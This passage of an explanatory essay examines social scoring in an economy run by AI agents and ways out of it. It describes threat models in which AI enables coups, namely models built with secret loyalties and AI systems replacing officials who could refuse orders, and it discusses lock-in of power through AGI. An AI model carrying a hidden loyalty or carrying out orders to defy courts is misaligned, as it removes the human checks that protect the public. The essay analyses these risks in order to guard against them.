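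Human discretion also harms people. A clerk who can overlook a penalty for a friend can also refuse a benefit to someone he dislikes, and consistent software would prevent both. One compromise is to require a named person to approve each eviction. Sienicki and Sienicki note that such reviewers need enough information, competence and time, and a practical ability to say no. An official who had to approve 1,000 evictions in an eight-hour day would have about 29 seconds for each. A court could also order the company to open the locks, but this would work only if the company obeyed.

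### Seizing power with AI

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers what might happen if somebody removed these human checks on purpose. People who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to help them, or at least not to resist. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways in which advanced AI could reduce that need:

- A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to him personally.
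- Someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into its models, which the army and other institutions would then install without knowing.
- A small group could have exclusive access to models that are far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

None of these routes requires scores, but scores would make seized power easier to keep. A ruler who controlled access to jobs and housing could punish opponents without arresting them, and could use their records to find them. He could also impose scoring on a country that had never wanted it.

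No army in 2026 could function without soldiers, so the most dramatic scenarios depend on future AI systems. Rival companies, foreign governments and divided armed forces might also resist a seizure of power. To preserve such rivalry, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI systems to follow the law instead of one person's orders, auditors to check them for secret loyalties, and several institutions to share access to the most powerful capabilities. Hadshar has since warned that power could also become concentrated more gradually, as inequality rises and people become less able to understand events.

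### How long it could last

Past regimes have ended partly because rulers died, their successors disagreed, and institutions drifted from their founders' aims. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at all relevant tasks, could remove these causes of change. *Lock-in* is their term for fixing some feature of the future for a very long time.

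Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that it would become technically feasible for an institution to pursue its goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, not that it will happen. In their argument, the institution could first store a detailed account of its goals, including digital minds that could explain how to apply them to new cases. It could then have AGI systems carry out those goals. These systems wouldn't age, and the institution could check them against the stored originals. If it also had overwhelming economic and military power, no rebel or foreign enemy could overthrow it.

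The storage step is the easiest to defend. Suppose each copy of a file has a one-in-1,000 chance of corruption each year, and the institution restores damaged copies every year to match the majority. The chance of losing the majority in any one year is about one in 330,000 with three copies and about one in eight trillion with nine. These figures assume that copies fail independently, so a virus that infected all of them would be a much bigger danger than ordinary decay.

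The assumption of overwhelming power is harder to defend, since several strong countries or companies would each have a reason to stop the others from gaining it. Some people who take lock-in seriously have also doubted the argument. Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* lists lock-in among the weakest points in the blog's own case that this century is so important, and calls the blog's earlier discussion of the idea "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* is more thorough, but its conclusion still depends on an institution becoming dominant and building AGI that reliably does what the institution wants.

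A credit bureau or a landlords' association has nothing like that power, so a scoring economy risks very long lock-in mainly if a dominant government or alliance decides to preserve it. Even without such support, the six mechanisms could make reform slow and expensive for decades.

### Which ways out survive an agent economy

Some of the forces that could break a scoring system would weaken if AI agents also ran the economy, and at least one might become stronger.

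| Way out | What it works against | If agents run the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming | Scores that need to be accurate | Survives, though agents also make gaming easier to detect |
| Rival scorers | Shared scores and missing evidence | Survives if rivals collect their own evidence |
| Divided bureaucracies | Pressure on officials | Weakens if every ministry relies on the same agents |
| Courts | Unlawful penalties | Survives while those who control the software obey rulings |
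| Elections | Hidden opposition | Survives while ballots are secret and losers leave office |
| Exit | Any local scoring system | Weakens if records follow people |

Rival scorers are the most promising remedy. An agent can check five scores almost as easily as one, and a landlord who already uses five loses little by dropping the worst. This would do much to end the deadlock over the established score. But if the five scorers copy each other's flags, nobody has a real alternative.

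Courts and elections are more powerful because they can end a scoring system outright instead of just competing with it, but they are also more fragile. A court that strikes down a scoring law, as the Dutch court did with SyRI, needs the government to comply. If AI agents carry out the government's orders in place of officials and police officers, those people can't refuse to help it ignore the court. Voters who had also lost their economic leverage would have few ways left to pressure the government.

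How easily people can escape their scores depends on how widely their records are shared. A tenant can escape a bad rating by moving to a city where landlords never see it. AI agents could make the move easier by finding her a flat and a job there, but they could also let her new landlord buy her old ratings in a second.

### Expiry dates, the right to leave and practice runs

An expiry date on records of dissent limits how much money people can lose by speaking out. If criticising the scores adds $300 a year to someone's rent and loan payments, cutting the life of the record from seven years to one reduces the total from $2,100 to $300. In the threshold model, the shorter record raises people's thresholds for joining a protest by less, so a protest is more likely to get going. The expiry date works only if it applies to every copy of the record and the critic can't lose more points each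 year for the same remark.

The law behind a score can have an expiry date too. Suppose a parliament splits 48 to 48 over a scoring law. An ordinary law would stay in force because a motion to repeal it would fail, but a law that lapses after five years would end because a motion to renew it would fail. Supporters of an expiring law therefore have to find a majority every few years, although they may find it easily if renewal becomes a routine that nobody debates.

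A right to refuse scoring offers little protection when people with good scores choose to share theirs. Suppose 100 applicants have scores from 1 to 100 and may keep them private. If everyone does, a landlord assumes each applicant has the average score of 50.5. The 50 people above that average have a reason to show their scores. Once they do, the average of the others is 25.5, so about half of them show theirs too. This continues until almost the only people hiding their scores are those with very low ones. To offer much protection, the right would have to stop landlords from asking for a score or holding its absence against an applicant. Landlords would also need another way to limit their risk, such as a deposit or a guarantor.

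A manual fallback deals with dependence most directly. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend independent backup systems, retained human expertise and tested procedures for switching over. The housing agency could turn off its agents for one day a month. About 545 claims would arrive on a normal working day, and its ten officials could decide only 50. The agency would discover this shortage before a real emergency and could plan for it, perhaps by continuing existing payments automatically and having officials handle only urgent new claims. If a tenth of the year's claims were urgent, the agency would need 11 officials to decide them all.

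The fallback also has to be independent of the system it replaces. If officials relied on the agents' risk labels during a practice day, they would repeat many of the agents' mistakes by hand. They would need the original documents, and another way to check identities if the usual one relied on the same agents. Someone also needs the authority to order the switch and a reason to use it. An agency head who is rated on how quickly the agency pays claims might cancel the practice days first.
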